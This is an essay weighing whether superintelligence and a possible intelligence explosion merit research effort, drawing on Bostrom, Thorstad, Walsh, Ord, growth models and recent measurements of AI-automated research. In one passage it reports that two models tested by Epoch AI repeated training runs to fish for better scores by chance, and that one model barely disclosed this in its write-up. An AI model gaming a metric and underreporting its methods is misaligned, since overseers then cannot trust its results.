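*Superintelligence* opens with a fable about some sparrows who decide that an owl would make their lives easier. One of them, Scronkfinkle, suggests learning to tame owls before bringing one home. The elder replies that taming an owl sounds very hard, and that they should start by finding an egg, which will be hard enough. Most of the flock flies off to look for one. The few who stay behind soon find that the elder was right about the difficulty, especially with no owl to practise on, and they work in constant fear that the others will come back with an egg. Bostrom dedicates the book to Scronkfinkle, but his fable is consistent with Aaronson's point that people can hardly study the problem yet. In the fable, that difficulty doesn't make the problem safe to leave alone.

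Bostrom's last chapter puts this more formally, under the heading "Philosophy with a deadline". Grace (2015), in *Superintelligence 29*, a guide to the chapter for an online reading group, summarises the reasoning. A discovery moves the arrival of some piece of information to an earlier date. For many questions in mathematics and philosophy the date hardly matters, and later people or machines will be better equipped to answer them anyway. For a question about how to make a superintelligence safe, an answer that comes too late may be worth nothing. So people who could work on either should prefer the urgent questions to the timeless ones. (Bostrom passes on a colleague's remark that a Fields Medal shows its winner could have done something important and didn't.)

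Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, disagreed. He said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. It might be a real problem in hundreds or thousands of years, but he didn't know how to work on it productively now. In IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, Russell answers that the time to start on a problem depends on how long the solution will take as well as when the problem will arrive. He asks whether people would wait until 2068 to act if astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069.

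Russell compares AI to an approaching asteroid, but astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path, and engineers would know roughly what they had to push and how hard. With AI, nobody knew when it would arrive or how long the safety work would take. Another of his comparisons, retold in TIME's *Stuart Russell*, is closer in this respect. An alien civilisation e-mails to say that it will arrive in thirty to fifty years, and receives an automatic reply that humanity is out of the office. Ng's Mars analogy also has a weakness, which a member of Grace's reading group pointed out. People would notice if Mars were filling up, but they might find it much harder to notice when safety work becomes possible, and that might happen after the work was needed.

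### An expected-value sum

Suppose a researcher cares only about the 8 billion people now alive. She thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that superintelligence arrives in their lifetimes and, if it does, a 10 per cent chance that it kills everybody without her work to prevent it. That makes a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, or 80 million expected deaths. She is fairly confident that a career in public health would instead save 100 lives. Working on AI would save more lives in expectation if she had more than a 1 in 800,000 chance (100 divided by 80 million) of preventing a catastrophe that would otherwise happen.

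People can reasonably argue about her first two numbers, and either might be off by a factor of ten. But she has no evidence for choosing among widely different estimates of the chance that her own work makes the difference. If that chance is one in ten thousand, her career in AI would save an expected 8,000 lives. If it is one in a million, the figure is 80, slightly fewer than she would save in public health. At one in a hundred million it is less than one life, and at one in ten billion it is less than a hundredth of a life.

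If she averages her four guesses, treating them as equally likely, AI work is worth about 2,000 lives, twenty times as much as public health. But 99 per cent of this comes from the highest guess. Suppose she adds a fifth possibility, just as likely as the others, that her work does as much harm as the good in her highest guess. The average then falls to 16 lives and she should go into public health after all, even though she has learned nothing new about AI.

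The fifth possibility isn't far-fetched. Bostrom describes an argument, one version of which he found in Eric Drexler's writing on nanotechnology, that people should develop a technology at once because it is dangerous. The argument is that society will prepare only when it takes the danger seriously, and will take it seriously only when a large research effort is under way. An effort that starts earlier will take longer to succeed, which leaves more time to prepare. Bostrom doesn't endorse this argument, but it shows how two people who agree entirely about the stakes can push in opposite directions, in which case at least one of them is doing harm.

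His own advice was to choose work that looks good in many scenarios and on many moral views, and he suggested analysing strategy and building a group of capable people who could respond to new information. A reader in Grace's group objected that somebody who maximises expected value should care only about the average, but allowed that the advice makes sense if people habitually overrate the good their projects will do. People very likely do, and the sum above is extremely sensitive to that error.

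### Baez asks what to do with his life

In the summer of 2010 the mathematical physicist John Baez gave up the subjects he was known for, n-categories and quantum gravity, and began interviewing people to help decide what to do next. In *This Week's Finds (Week 313)*, Baez (2011) asked Yudkowsky more or less directly whether to work on AI or the environment. Baez believed that a mass extinction was under way and that even small actions might affect which species survived. He also thought self-improving AI was a real possibility, but it might come too late to help, so he wanted some rough dates.

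Yudkowsky said that the Singularity's timing shouldn't decide whether it deserves researchers' attention. He began with an experiment in which researchers asked three groups of people how much extra tax they would pay to save birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answer was $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. People picture one oily bird and base their answer on that image. So anyone choosing between good causes has to think deliberately about scope (how much is at stake) and marginal impact, because their feelings won't reflect either.

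He told Baez that many people and billions of dollars were already going into saving species, while practically nobody was working on making AI safe. If ten people were working on the environment and millions on AI, he said, he could see sending the next dollar to the environment. He also argued that the difference between 95 and 80 per cent of species surviving the century was small compared with the difference between a universe where intelligent life thrives and one where it dies out. He didn't know exactly what Baez should do with his life, but he was willing to say "not environmentalism". He had "no idea" when AI would arrive, though he would be "genuinely and deeply shocked" if it took another century, and he said anyone inferring a median date from his behaviour would probably get something like 2030.

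Baez ended the interview by answering, "Ably argued!" In the LessWrong discussion of *John Baez Interviews with Eliezer (Parts 2 and 3)*, somebody complained that he had presumably gone straight back to his daily pursuits. Baez replied that he had already quit them. The interview had helped him decide against environmentalism "in the customary sense" and in favour of something new, which he thought should involve mathematics because he had spent forty years getting good at it. So the argument from marginal impact had persuaded him to change his work, but he chose something other than AI because of his comparative advantage in mathematics.

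Baez didn't accept the argument from scope. He said he might choose a high chance of doing a little good, such as teaching mathematics to undergraduates, over a very tiny chance of doing an enormous amount, such as preventing a hostile AI from taking over, and that neither choice need be irrational. A commenter replied that this was confused, because John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had proved that anyone whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts as if maximising the expected value of some quantity, called utility, and nobody can be averse to risk in utility itself. Baez answered that the theorem assumes people can list and rank their options, which someone changing careers can't do.

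He could have answered more simply that the theorem doesn't determine how utility depends on the number of lives saved. As the same commenter admitted, utility can grow more slowly than that number, and if it levels off, a person can consistently prefer the undergraduates. But she then has to accept that saving the second billion people matters less than saving the first, which is uncomfortable too.

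### Pascal's mugging

Baez found it odd that, in making the argument from scope, Yudkowsky had told him even *large* chances of saving the species were "just about impossible to trade off" against *tiny* chances of a better cosmic future. Four years earlier, Yudkowsky himself had named this kind of reasoning Pascal's mugging. In Bostrom's version, an unarmed mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with a reward. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the mugger raises the offer until the reward, multiplied by Pascal's tiny probability of getting it, is worth more than the wallet, and Pascal hands the wallet over. Philosophers call a theory of choice fanatical if it always prefers a small enough chance of a vast enough good to a certain, ordinary one.

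The researcher's calculation can easily become fanatical. In *My adventures in demonology*, Sandberg uses Bostrom's estimate that an extinction would put more than 10⁴⁶ possible future lives at risk. If the researcher uses that number instead of 8 billion, the break-even chance falls from one in 800,000 to one in 10⁴². Nobody could honestly claim to know that their chance of helping was lower than that. By this reasoning, she should work on AI, and so should every nurse and plumber who could conceivably make any difference to it, unless someone claims that another cause has 10⁶⁰ lives at stake.

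Sandberg looked for a probability below which people may ignore a risk. One possible threshold is one in 10 billion, since a smaller risk to the world would kill less than one person on average. But that standard would also let a chemist working alone run any experiment that was less than certain to kill him. Counting future lives lowers the threshold to below one in 10⁴⁶, and nobody knows how to estimate a probability that small.

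In an essay reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), Hanson made a related point about an imaginary company called UberTool, which plans to use its tools to improve its tools, in private, until it can take over most of the world's industries. The potential profits are so large that an investor might put money in even if the probability of success were tiny, but Hanson asked what would convince the investor that the probability was even that high. People tend to assume, without evidence, that an idea has at least a tiny probability of success. A LessWrong commenter suspected that people find it easier to imagine ever larger payoffs than ever smaller probabilities, which would make all such expected-value estimates too high.

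The philosopher David Thorstad disputes the size of the payoff instead. He argues that people who arrive at astronomical values often forget that humanity also has to survive all the later centuries. Suppose the risk of extinction is 20 per cent in every century. If humanity survives this century, it can expect to last five centuries on average, counting this one. If safety work cuts this century's risk from 20 per cent to 19, it adds a 1 per cent chance of those five centuries, or five extra years on average. In general, if the risk is r in every century, survivors can expect 1/r centuries. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk raises the chance of survival by f × r, so the gain is f × r × 1/r = f centuries, whatever the level of risk. Removing all of this century's risk is therefore worth one century of human life, which is a great deal but far less than 10⁴⁶ lives.

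The figure is astronomical only if the risk falls steeply after this century and stays low. If it fell to 0.1 per cent per century, survivors could expect a thousand centuries, and the same piece of safety work would be worth ten centuries. Defenders often expect such a fall, and Bostrom's reason is that a superintelligence would eliminate many of the other risks. Thorstad thinks they haven't argued for it nearly well enough. He also objects that they tend to assume future people will fill all the space available to them, and he separately doubts whether AI could improve itself as fast as the argument requires.

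### If only the living count

Most defenders reply that they never meant to rely on tiny probabilities. Chalmers thought human-level AI more likely than not this century. Yudkowsky has become far more pessimistic than he was in 2011. According to Big Think, he told a podcast that he realised on the day OpenAI launched that humanity "probably wasn't going to survive this". Someone who believes that is not arguing from a tiny probability, so the comparison with Pascal doesn't apply.

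This deals with the probability of the event, but Baez was talking about the chance that one person's work would prevent it, which can be tiny even if the event is nearly certain. Defenders can fairly reply that the same is true of voting or joining a large vaccination campaign. If a thousand researchers each have one chance in 100,000 of making the difference, together they have roughly one chance in a hundred, and nobody thinks it fanatical to act on odds like those. The reply works only if the individual chances are that large, and nobody could supply an estimate of them.

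The other reply is that the case doesn't need future generations. The researcher's first sum used only the people now alive, and somebody who doesn't want to die has reason enough to care. Counting only the living removes the 10⁴⁶ lives from the argument, and most of Thorstad's objections with them. But it also changes what people should do, as Bostrom noticed. Almost everybody now alive will be dead within a century. If a friendly superintelligence could keep them alive and healthy indefinitely, each year of delay means that more of them die before it arrives. Bostrom concludes that people who count only the living should probably want faster progress, even at some extra risk of extinction, while people who count future generations should probably want it slower. The philosopher Nicholas Agar also prefers speed, but for a different reason. In *Don't worry about superintelligence*, he thinks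 it rational to assume that people will solve the problem of an unfriendly superintelligence, and doesn't want fear of a very improbable disaster to delay the benefits.

About 60 million people die each year, which is 0.75 per cent of 8 billion. If superintelligence would save all of them, then delaying it by a year benefits people alive today only if the delay reduces the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. Safety research that doesn't delay superintelligence avoids this trade-off, so people can favour it whether they count only the living or future generations as well.

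## The case that an intelligence explosion is too unlikely to plan for

The argument from the stakes depends on superintelligence having a real chance of arriving, and most people who make that argument expect an intelligence explosion to bring it about. Thorstad thinks they exaggerate the payoff and have given no good reason to expect the explosion. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level, though other sceptics deny both, but he doubts the growth that people expect to follow.

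Proponents of an intelligence explosion usually expect intelligence to grow faster than exponentially. If it doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and reaches infinity at 18. Such growth also has to be sustained, and Thorstad cites world population as a warning that it may not be. The population grew exponentially or even faster for much of the twentieth century, and under a famous model from 1960 it would have become infinite by 2026. In 2019 the United Nations expected it to level off at around 11 billion.

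### Why growth might slow

Thorstad puts the burden of proof on the people who predict the explosion. He says the claim that growth will be sustained at these rates is extraordinary, so it needs extraordinary evidence, and showing that such growth is physically possible isn't enough.

He then argues that ideas get harder to find because researchers find the easy ones first. The number of drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, fell from more than forty in the 1950s to fewer than one in the 2000s. Chip makers kept Moore's law going from 1971 to 2014, but the productivity of their research fell eighteenfold, and they made up the difference with enormous increases in labour and money. Thorstad accepts that machines would cope better than people with the amount there is to know, which is one reason research slows down, but they would still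 have only the harder ideas left to find.

One obstacle can also slow a whole process. If an engineer can make nine-tenths of a program run as fast as she likes but can't speed up the rest, the program gets at most ten times faster. Better hardware needs mines, factories and power stations, and nobody can suddenly start building those thousands of times faster. Hardware faces physical limits too, since the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and chips overheat if engineers run much more power through them.

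Lastly, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the things that produce it. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a study in which Neil Thompson and colleagues found that exponential increases in computing power had brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding.

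The evidence from chess is weaker than it looks. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that chess ratings are logarithmic. Each 400-point gain multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten, so when a rating rises linearly, the odds rise exponentially. The progress of chess computers can correctly be described as linear or exponential, and nobody has shown which scale is right for intelligence.

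Much of Thorstad's other evidence comes from hardware, drugs and farming, but AI software has a different record so far. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the computing power needed to train a model to the standard of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026. That doesn't refute Thorstad's argument, because he expects early improvements to be easy to find.

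### What Chalmers and Bostrom offered

Thorstad also examines the two best-known philosophical defences of the explosion. One, by Chalmers, relies on the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers supported it with the example of Alan Turing, who was only somewhat better at design than the average person but designed a computer, while the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad answers that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. The example also conflates intelligence with a talent for design, since many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was and didn't invent the computer.

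Bostrom models the speed at which a machine's intelligence rises as the design effort going into it, weighted by quality, divided by its "recalcitrance", or how much effort each further improvement takes. If the machine does the designing, effort rises in proportion to its intelligence, I, so constant recalcitrance gives only exponential growth. For an explosion, Bostrom needed recalcitrance to fall in proportion to 1/I, which makes the speed proportional to I². He got this by supposing that computers had doubled in capacity every eighteen months while the effort going into them stayed roughly constant. Thorstad replies that the effort didn't stay constant, as chip makers found, and that the corrected history is evidence against an explosion.

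Bostrom's other reasons include the possibility that one clever software insight will be enough, bigger data sets, and faster hardware. Thorstad regards the first as a restatement of the original hope. He finds the other two improvements plausible but thinks nobody has shown that they would lead to superintelligence. He remarks that humanity already has the Library of Congress, which has helped only to a limited extent. Data and hardware drove most of the progress in AI after 2014, so he may have passed over them too quickly, though they haven't produced an intelligence explosion.

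A commenter on Riley Harris's summary of Thorstad's paper asked what evidence, short of the explosion itself, would convince Thorstad. Strong evidence would be a measurement showing that improvements to AI are making further improvements come faster. Since 2025, several groups have tried to produce such a measurement.

### Dogs, series and limits

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, came to a similar conclusion earlier. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), he expected machines to exceed human intelligence within thirty or forty years, but thought people might have to program much of the improvement "painfully" themselves. He gave six arguments against runaway growth. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy had earlier made much the same arguments, but in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) he reexamined all six and concluded that they were weaker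 than they seemed.

Walsh first uses Vinge's example of a dog, which won't play chess however fast it thinks. Yampolskiy answers that a dog's brain is a neural network much like a person's, and that with thousands of years of training it might play a decent game, though he admits that nobody can settle this without simulating a dog. Walsh also sees no reason why human intelligence should be the tipping point. Yampolskiy replies, in an argument similar to Aaronson's about thresholds, that a person with unlimited time and paper can compute anything a computer can. That may make human intelligence special, but it has no bearing on how quickly an intelligence can improve itself.

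Two of Walsh's arguments concern limits. The first is that physics limits every machine, and intelligence may have its own limits, just as primates' brains seem to limit how many stable relationships they can maintain. The second is that no amount of improvement will let a computer solve a mathematically undecidable problem. Yampolskiy answers both well. The limits may be so far above us that we'd never notice them, and a machine can be far cleverer than people without solving undecidable problems.

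On diminishing returns, Walsh gives an example. Suppose the first improvement raises a system's intelligence by half its starting level, and each later improvement is half the size of the one before. The system can improve itself for ever, but

1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 2

so it never gets beyond twice its original intelligence. Yampolskiy replies that gains can shrink without the total having any limit, and gives the harmonic series, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, which grows past every number eventually. But "eventually" is doing a lot of work. The series needs 12,367 terms to pass 10 and about 272 million to pass 20. If every term is a generation of AI and takes a year to build, nobody would call it an explosion.

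Walsh's strongest argument is that being good at a task is different from being good at improving one's ability to do it. He pointed out that deep learning had made computers much better at recognising speech, but the improvements to deep learning itself had come from people. Yampolskiy concedes that this is probably the best of Walsh's six arguments. He answers that a superintelligence would by definition be better than people at everything, including AI research. That is true, but the explosion is supposed to explain how we get a superintelligence, so the objection concerns the systems that come before it, which researchers can now test.

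### Thinking and experiment

In *Thinkism*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly makes a different objection. He imagines that a machine cleverer than any human appears on the web on Kurzweil's ninety-seventh birthday, in 2045, and asks what happens the next day. His answer is "not much". Nobody can find out how cells age just by reading and thinking about every existing paper, because the necessary data don't exist yet. Somebody has to run the experiments, which can't go faster than the processes in living cells. Physicists a thousand times cleverer than today's would still need a particle collider. Computers can simulate a cell, but somebody then has to check the simulation against real cells, and that also takes time.

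Kelly agrees that such a machine would speed science up, perhaps by a lot. But he objects to the idea that it could solve problems by thought alone, which he calls "thinkism", and concludes that people can relax.

Kelly is surely right that AI could not cure old age over a weekend. But AI research is unusual because its experiments are mostly computer programs. They take anywhere from seconds to months, and better software can shorten many of them. Kelly's objection still applies to AI research, but its strength depends on how much computing power and time each improvement needs, and whether those needs fall as the software gets better.

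### A model of the feedback

Economists have a simple model for this, which Charles Jones developed in 1995 for research in general. Let A be the level of AI software, measured by how much useful work it gets out of a given amount of computing power, and let L be the amount of research labour. Then, leaving out a constant,

growth rate of A = L^λ · A^(−β)

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how well researchers work side by side. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is lower, they duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. As Thorstad says, growth slows as A rises if the number of human researchers is fixed and β is above zero.

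Now suppose that AI does the research. On a fixed stock of chips, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many artificial researchers, so L rises in step with A. Setting L = A gives

growth rate of A = A^(λ−β)

and growth accelerates only if λ is greater than β. Each time A doubles, its growth rate changes by a factor of 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last.

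Suppose the first doubling takes a year and λ is 1. If β is 0.8, each doubling takes 2^(−0.2), or about 0.87, times as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings would then take 1 + 0.87 + 0.87² + … = 1/(1 − 0.87), or about 7.7 years. If β is 1.2, each doubling takes about 1.15 times as long as the one before, and the total time grows without limit.

| | β = 0.8 | β = 1 | β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
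| Each doubling, compared with the last | 0.87 times as long | same | 1.15 times as long |
| Time to grow a thousandfold | 5.8 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| Time to grow a millionfold | 7.2 years | 20 years | 101 years |
| Time to reach infinity | 7.7 years | never | never |

Ideas get harder to find in all three columns, so Thorstad's fishing argument can't rule out an explosion on its own. Several people made this point under Harris's summary. Another participant defended the paper, saying that Thorstad lists diminishing returns as one reason for doubt and then asks for a strong argument on the other side. That reading is reasonable, but it makes the size of β matter much more than whether β exists.

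The model also gives a way to measure that size. When growth is steady, L^λ must be rising exactly as fast as A^β, so λ/β is the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of L. Epoch AI, in *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, treats this ratio as the number that decides between acceleration and slowdown. Thorstad's own best example comes out surprisingly high. From 1971 to 2014 transistor counts doubled about every two years, roughly 21 times in all, while research effort rose eighteenfold, which is only about four doublings. That makes λ/β about 5. If better chips had supplied the chip industry's researchers in the same proportion, progress would have accelerated until it ran into physics. (Thorstad could reply that doubling the transistors doesn't double the thinking, which is why his point about intelligence and its inputs matters more to his case than the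 fish do.)

### What limits do to it

The 7.7 years shouldn't be taken literally. In the column with β = 0.8, the twentieth doubling takes 26 days and the fortieth about 39 hours. The 126th takes less than a second, by which time the software would be about 10³⁸ times as efficient as when it started. Long before that, the software would run out of room for improvement. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level code that already uses half of what a chip can do, and so can become at most twice as good. Growth would then level off in an S-curve, like the population's, and what matters is how much the software improves first. Twenty doublings followed by a plateau would still be a millionfold improvement in about seven years.

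Computing power may impose a limit sooner. Artificial researchers need chips for their experiments, and more efficient software doesn't supply more chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* covers this problem and was published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. On one common assumption about how poorly thinking substitutes for computing power, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make AI software progress only about thirty times as fast as today. The sceptics see this as a real ceiling, although it would still allow a year of progress at today's pace about every twelve days.

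Adding research labour may also have limited benefits. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, observes that a factory owner can always double output by duplicating the factory, but a second laboratory that repeats the first one's work adds almost nothing. Progress depends on how well researchers can divide a problem and combine the results. If that skill improves too slowly, λ falls as the number of researchers rises, and automation speeds up research without making it accelerate indefinitely.

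Even if the sceptics are right that growth won't accelerate, however, software could still improve fast enough to be worth planning for. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that soon after AI can do the research, companies could run far more artificial researchers than there are leading human ones. Suppose this makes progress ten times faster and β is 1.2, the sceptics' case. Each doubling would still take longer than the one before, but the first would take five weeks, and the software would improve a thousandfold in two years.

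### How short a loop can get

The equation also assumes that each improvement feeds back into research at once, but somebody first has to design, train and deploy the next system. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, calls this delay the generation time and argues that people who model intelligence explosions have neglected it.

He shows that growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if two conditions hold. The total gains must be unlimited, and the generations must get shorter so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into a finite period. In Walsh's example the total gains have a limit, so growth can't reach infinity however short the generations are. Yampolskiy's harmonic series meets the first condition, and would reach infinity if the generations shortened fast enough. But if generations have any minimum length, growth can't reach infinity in a finite time, however fast the gains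 increase.

If the gains in the worked case feed back only once every three months, with the same equation and β = 0.8, about 31 generations fit into the 7.7 years. The software ends up roughly 9,000 times as good as at the start, rather than infinitely good as in the continuous version.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that anyone can push generation times close to zero. Rewriting the tools around a model can take seconds, but training a new model takes months, and developing a new way of making chips takes decades. He expects the quick loops to run out of improvements if the slow ones don't advance. He therefore expects progress to grow exponentially at human speed, then accelerate as machines shorten the loop, then settle into a much faster exponential when the loop can't get any shorter, and finally level off.

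This is a more careful version of the sceptics' conclusion, but Ord doesn't find it comforting. Even if AI made research ten times faster and the pace then stayed constant, each year would bring a decade's progress, and people would have a tenth of the time to respond to it. He also warns that nobody can confirm or rule out an explosion by measuring returns over a short stretch, because the outcome depends on the whole curve. He would like companies to report their generation times.

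### Where the numbers stand

Cunningham and colleagues, mostly economists, have made the most thorough attempt so far to measure the loop. They assume that AI software has become about three times as efficient each year, and that research effort (people and computing power together) has also tripled each year. On those figures λ/β is 1, the border between acceleration and slowdown.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much more productive researchers become when models get better, rather than assuming that research labour rises in step with efficiency. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and estimate that software has to become about 15 per cent more efficient to gain a point on it. For the loop to sustain itself, a one-point gain must therefore raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent. From engineers' reports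 of how much AI helps them, they estimate that a one-point gain has raised productivity by about 9 per cent since coding agents arrived. They conclude that AI progress is not yet self-accelerating, but that the figure has been rising and could cross the threshold soon.

The 9 per cent is very uncertain. Technical workers in one survey thought AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic reported a figure of about four times for one of its models, and people are poor judges of such gains. The 15 per cent threshold is no more certain. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that software efficiency rises tenfold a year. With that estimate in the same formula, and research effort still tripling, the threshold drops to about 7 per cent, which the loop would already have passed. But research effort may well have grown faster than that, which would raise the threshold again.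 OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing going to internal coding by AI had risen a hundredfold in six months.

The best available estimates put the feedback loop of AI improving AI close to the threshold for an intelligence explosion. A plausible change to one number would reverse the conclusion, which weakens the case for confidence either way.

### What AI does in AI research

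We can also judge the loop by how much of the research AI can do. According to the *Technical primer* published by Britain's AI Security Institute in November 2026, AI agents write and run code, repair research systems and carry out experiments, and in some projects they propose and test their own ideas. People still set the priorities and judge which results to follow up. The Chinese business site Huxiu reports in *递归自我改进* ("Recursive self-improvement", 2026) that AI writes more than 75 per cent of Google's production code, but that only 11.9 per cent of proposed code changes there went through with little human involvement.

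In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, David Owen and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI (2026) tested whether AI can make a discovery in AI research from start to finish. For comparison, they chose a training method that human researchers had recently published, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. They used two leading models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, neither of which had seen the paper on that method. They gave each model 3,000 hours of AI chip time but no internet access, and asked it to invent a training method that beat a strong existing one. Then they compared the results with those of the human method.

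Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Sol's achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gains on a generous reading, but it made training much slower, and adjusting for that reduced the figure to 15 per cent. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until they got a better score by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" and hardly mentioned them in its write-up. Owen and Bye had to check everything by hand, which defeats much of the purpose of automating the work.

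The researchers also tested newer models that had probably seen the paper in training. GPT-6 Astra did best, apparently by partly reconstructing the method from memory, but it also fell short of the original. So models struggle to carry out ideas as well as to have them. The test covered only one discovery, and the models have already been overtaken, but the result supports Walsh's distinction. Models that can do a skilled programmer's work for hours were still poor at improving how models learn.

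There is some evidence of AI improving AI without help. Huxiu's explainer *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026) ("How is AI learning, step by step, to improve itself?") describes a system called AIDE² that ran unattended for eight days and made seven successive improvements to itself, which also helped on tasks it hadn't encountered before. It changed the program around the model, not the model itself. Nobody has shown publicly that the improved version was better at making the *next* improvement, which an explosion requires.

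### How low is low enough

Thorstad thinks that if he is right about growth, people who worry about extinction have more to explain. If superintelligence arrives slowly, rivals have time to catch up and the public has time to react, so it is harder to see how one machine could take control of the world. A less powerful machine might be unable to destroy humanity even if it tried. Safety work also becomes less urgent, because methods designed for today's systems might be useless for later ones, as methods for the rule-based programs of the 1980s would be now, and because later generations will probably be richer and better informed. Thorstad notes that belief in the singularity has helped move charitable money away from global health.

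The last of his three points is the most relevant to a researcher choosing a career. It is an argument for waiting, so its strength depends on how long researchers can wait. It was stronger when the dangerous systems seemed likely to have nothing in common with existing ones.

Thorstad doesn't give a probability for an intelligence explosion. In the 2022 working-paper version of *Against the singularity hypothesis*, he recommended "very low credence" and called the growth assumptions "implausible". By 2024 he had softened these to "low" and "undersupported". He also cites a 2016 survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave a 10 per cent chance that superintelligence would follow within two years of human-level AI. A 10 per cent chance could be called low and still be too high to ignore if the outcome were disastrous.

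The probability below which superintelligence is too unlikely to work on depends on what else a researcher could do. Suppose again that a researcher could save 100 lives in public health, and thinks superintelligence, if it comes, has a 10 per cent chance of killing all 8 billion people. If her work on AI has one chance in 100,000 of preventing that, it would save an expected 8,000 lives if superintelligence comes. She should then choose AI if the probability of superintelligence is above 1.25 per cent. If her chance is one in a million, the probability has to be above 12.5 per cent. If her chance is one in ten million, she should choose public health even if superintelligence is certain.

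So calling an intelligence explosion likely or unlikely doesn't settle whether it deserves attention. Her calculation also depends on the probability of superintelligence arriving by any route, while the sceptics' arguments are mostly about one route. A person could give an intelligence explosion a 1 per cent chance and still expect machines to overtake people gradually by 2050, as Walsh more or less did. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) claims only that preliminary evidence makes an explosion possible, and concludes that governments should urgently prepare for one. A government gives up much less by planning for an explosion than a researcher does by devoting a career to it, so a smaller probability can justify planning.

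After giving his six arguments against the Singularity, Walsh still wrote that people need to "start planning today" for what AI will do to work and to war.

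## The case for putting present problems first

Walsh's case for planning doesn't depend on a Singularity. Other critics go further and say that the Singularity draws attention away from current problems that people know how to work on. Some mean that believers are avoiding reality. Others mean that talk of doom distracts the public and politicians from the harm AI does now, or that AI researchers have chosen a bad goal for their field. These complaints need different evidence, and answering one often doesn't answer the others.

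### Escapism

In 2008 the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum devoted an issue to the Singularity, and its introduction, *Waiting for the Rapture*, promised to present the idea "in all its loopy glory". In the same issue, *The Consciousness Conundrum*, by the science writer John Horgan, argued that enthusiasts underestimate the brain. They multiplied a quadrillion synapses by ten electrical spikes a second and concluded that a computer doing ten quadrillion operations a second would match a person. Their estimate assumes that the spikes do all the computing, but neuroscientists told Horgan that nobody had any idea how a brain produces a conscious mind.

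Horgan wrote that engineers and scientists should be working on deadly serious problems, including nuclear proliferation, poverty, famine, climate change and AIDS, rather than "indulging in escapist, pseudoscientific fantasies like the Singularity".

The word "escapist" suits some people better than others. Kurzweil had adopted an anti-ageing regimen in the hope of surviving until people could live for ever. The word suits Bostrom and Yudkowsky less well, because they think the Singularity may kill everybody. Even people who hope for the Singularity for bad reasons may be right that it's coming. Horgan's evidence about the brain was mostly evidence against copying one, and some of his evidence about computers soon went out of date. He reported that computers couldn't tell cats from dogs unless somebody painstakingly programmed them to. Within a few years they could learn to do it from examples,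 without anyone having explained consciousness.

Horgan's complaint about wasted effort was also weak in 2008, because so few engineers were working on the Singularity that moving them all to famine relief would have made little difference.

Horgan stands by his sentence from 2008, and he has a better case now. In *The Singularity Cult* (2025), he says he used to treat the Singularity as a harmless joke, but ChatGPT and the politics of the technology billionaires changed his mind. Altman had said that once there is a really powerful superintelligence, dealing with climate change won't be particularly difficult. Horgan answers that the server farms needed for such systems already use energy and water and add to pollution. His answer is an objection to building superintelligence, though, and a safety researcher who wants the companies to slow down could agree with most of it.

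### Distraction

In May 2023, leading AI scientists and company executives signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The next month, the Nature editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* (2023) argued that portraying AI as an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race to build it, which brings investment to AI companies and weakens the arguments for regulating them. The editorial added that talk of doomsday lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation.

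The philosopher Huw Price replied to the editorial twice, first with Matthew Connelly in *Nature and the Machines* (2023) and then in *Big bang, low bar* (2024). The second title roughly summarizes his view that a large enough catastrophe is worth discussing even if it is unlikely. Nature's editors could accept that principle and still think the discussion was making things worse. If they are right that it feeds a race, people who fear superintelligence have more reason than anyone to be careful about what they say, because many of them expect a race to lead to disaster.

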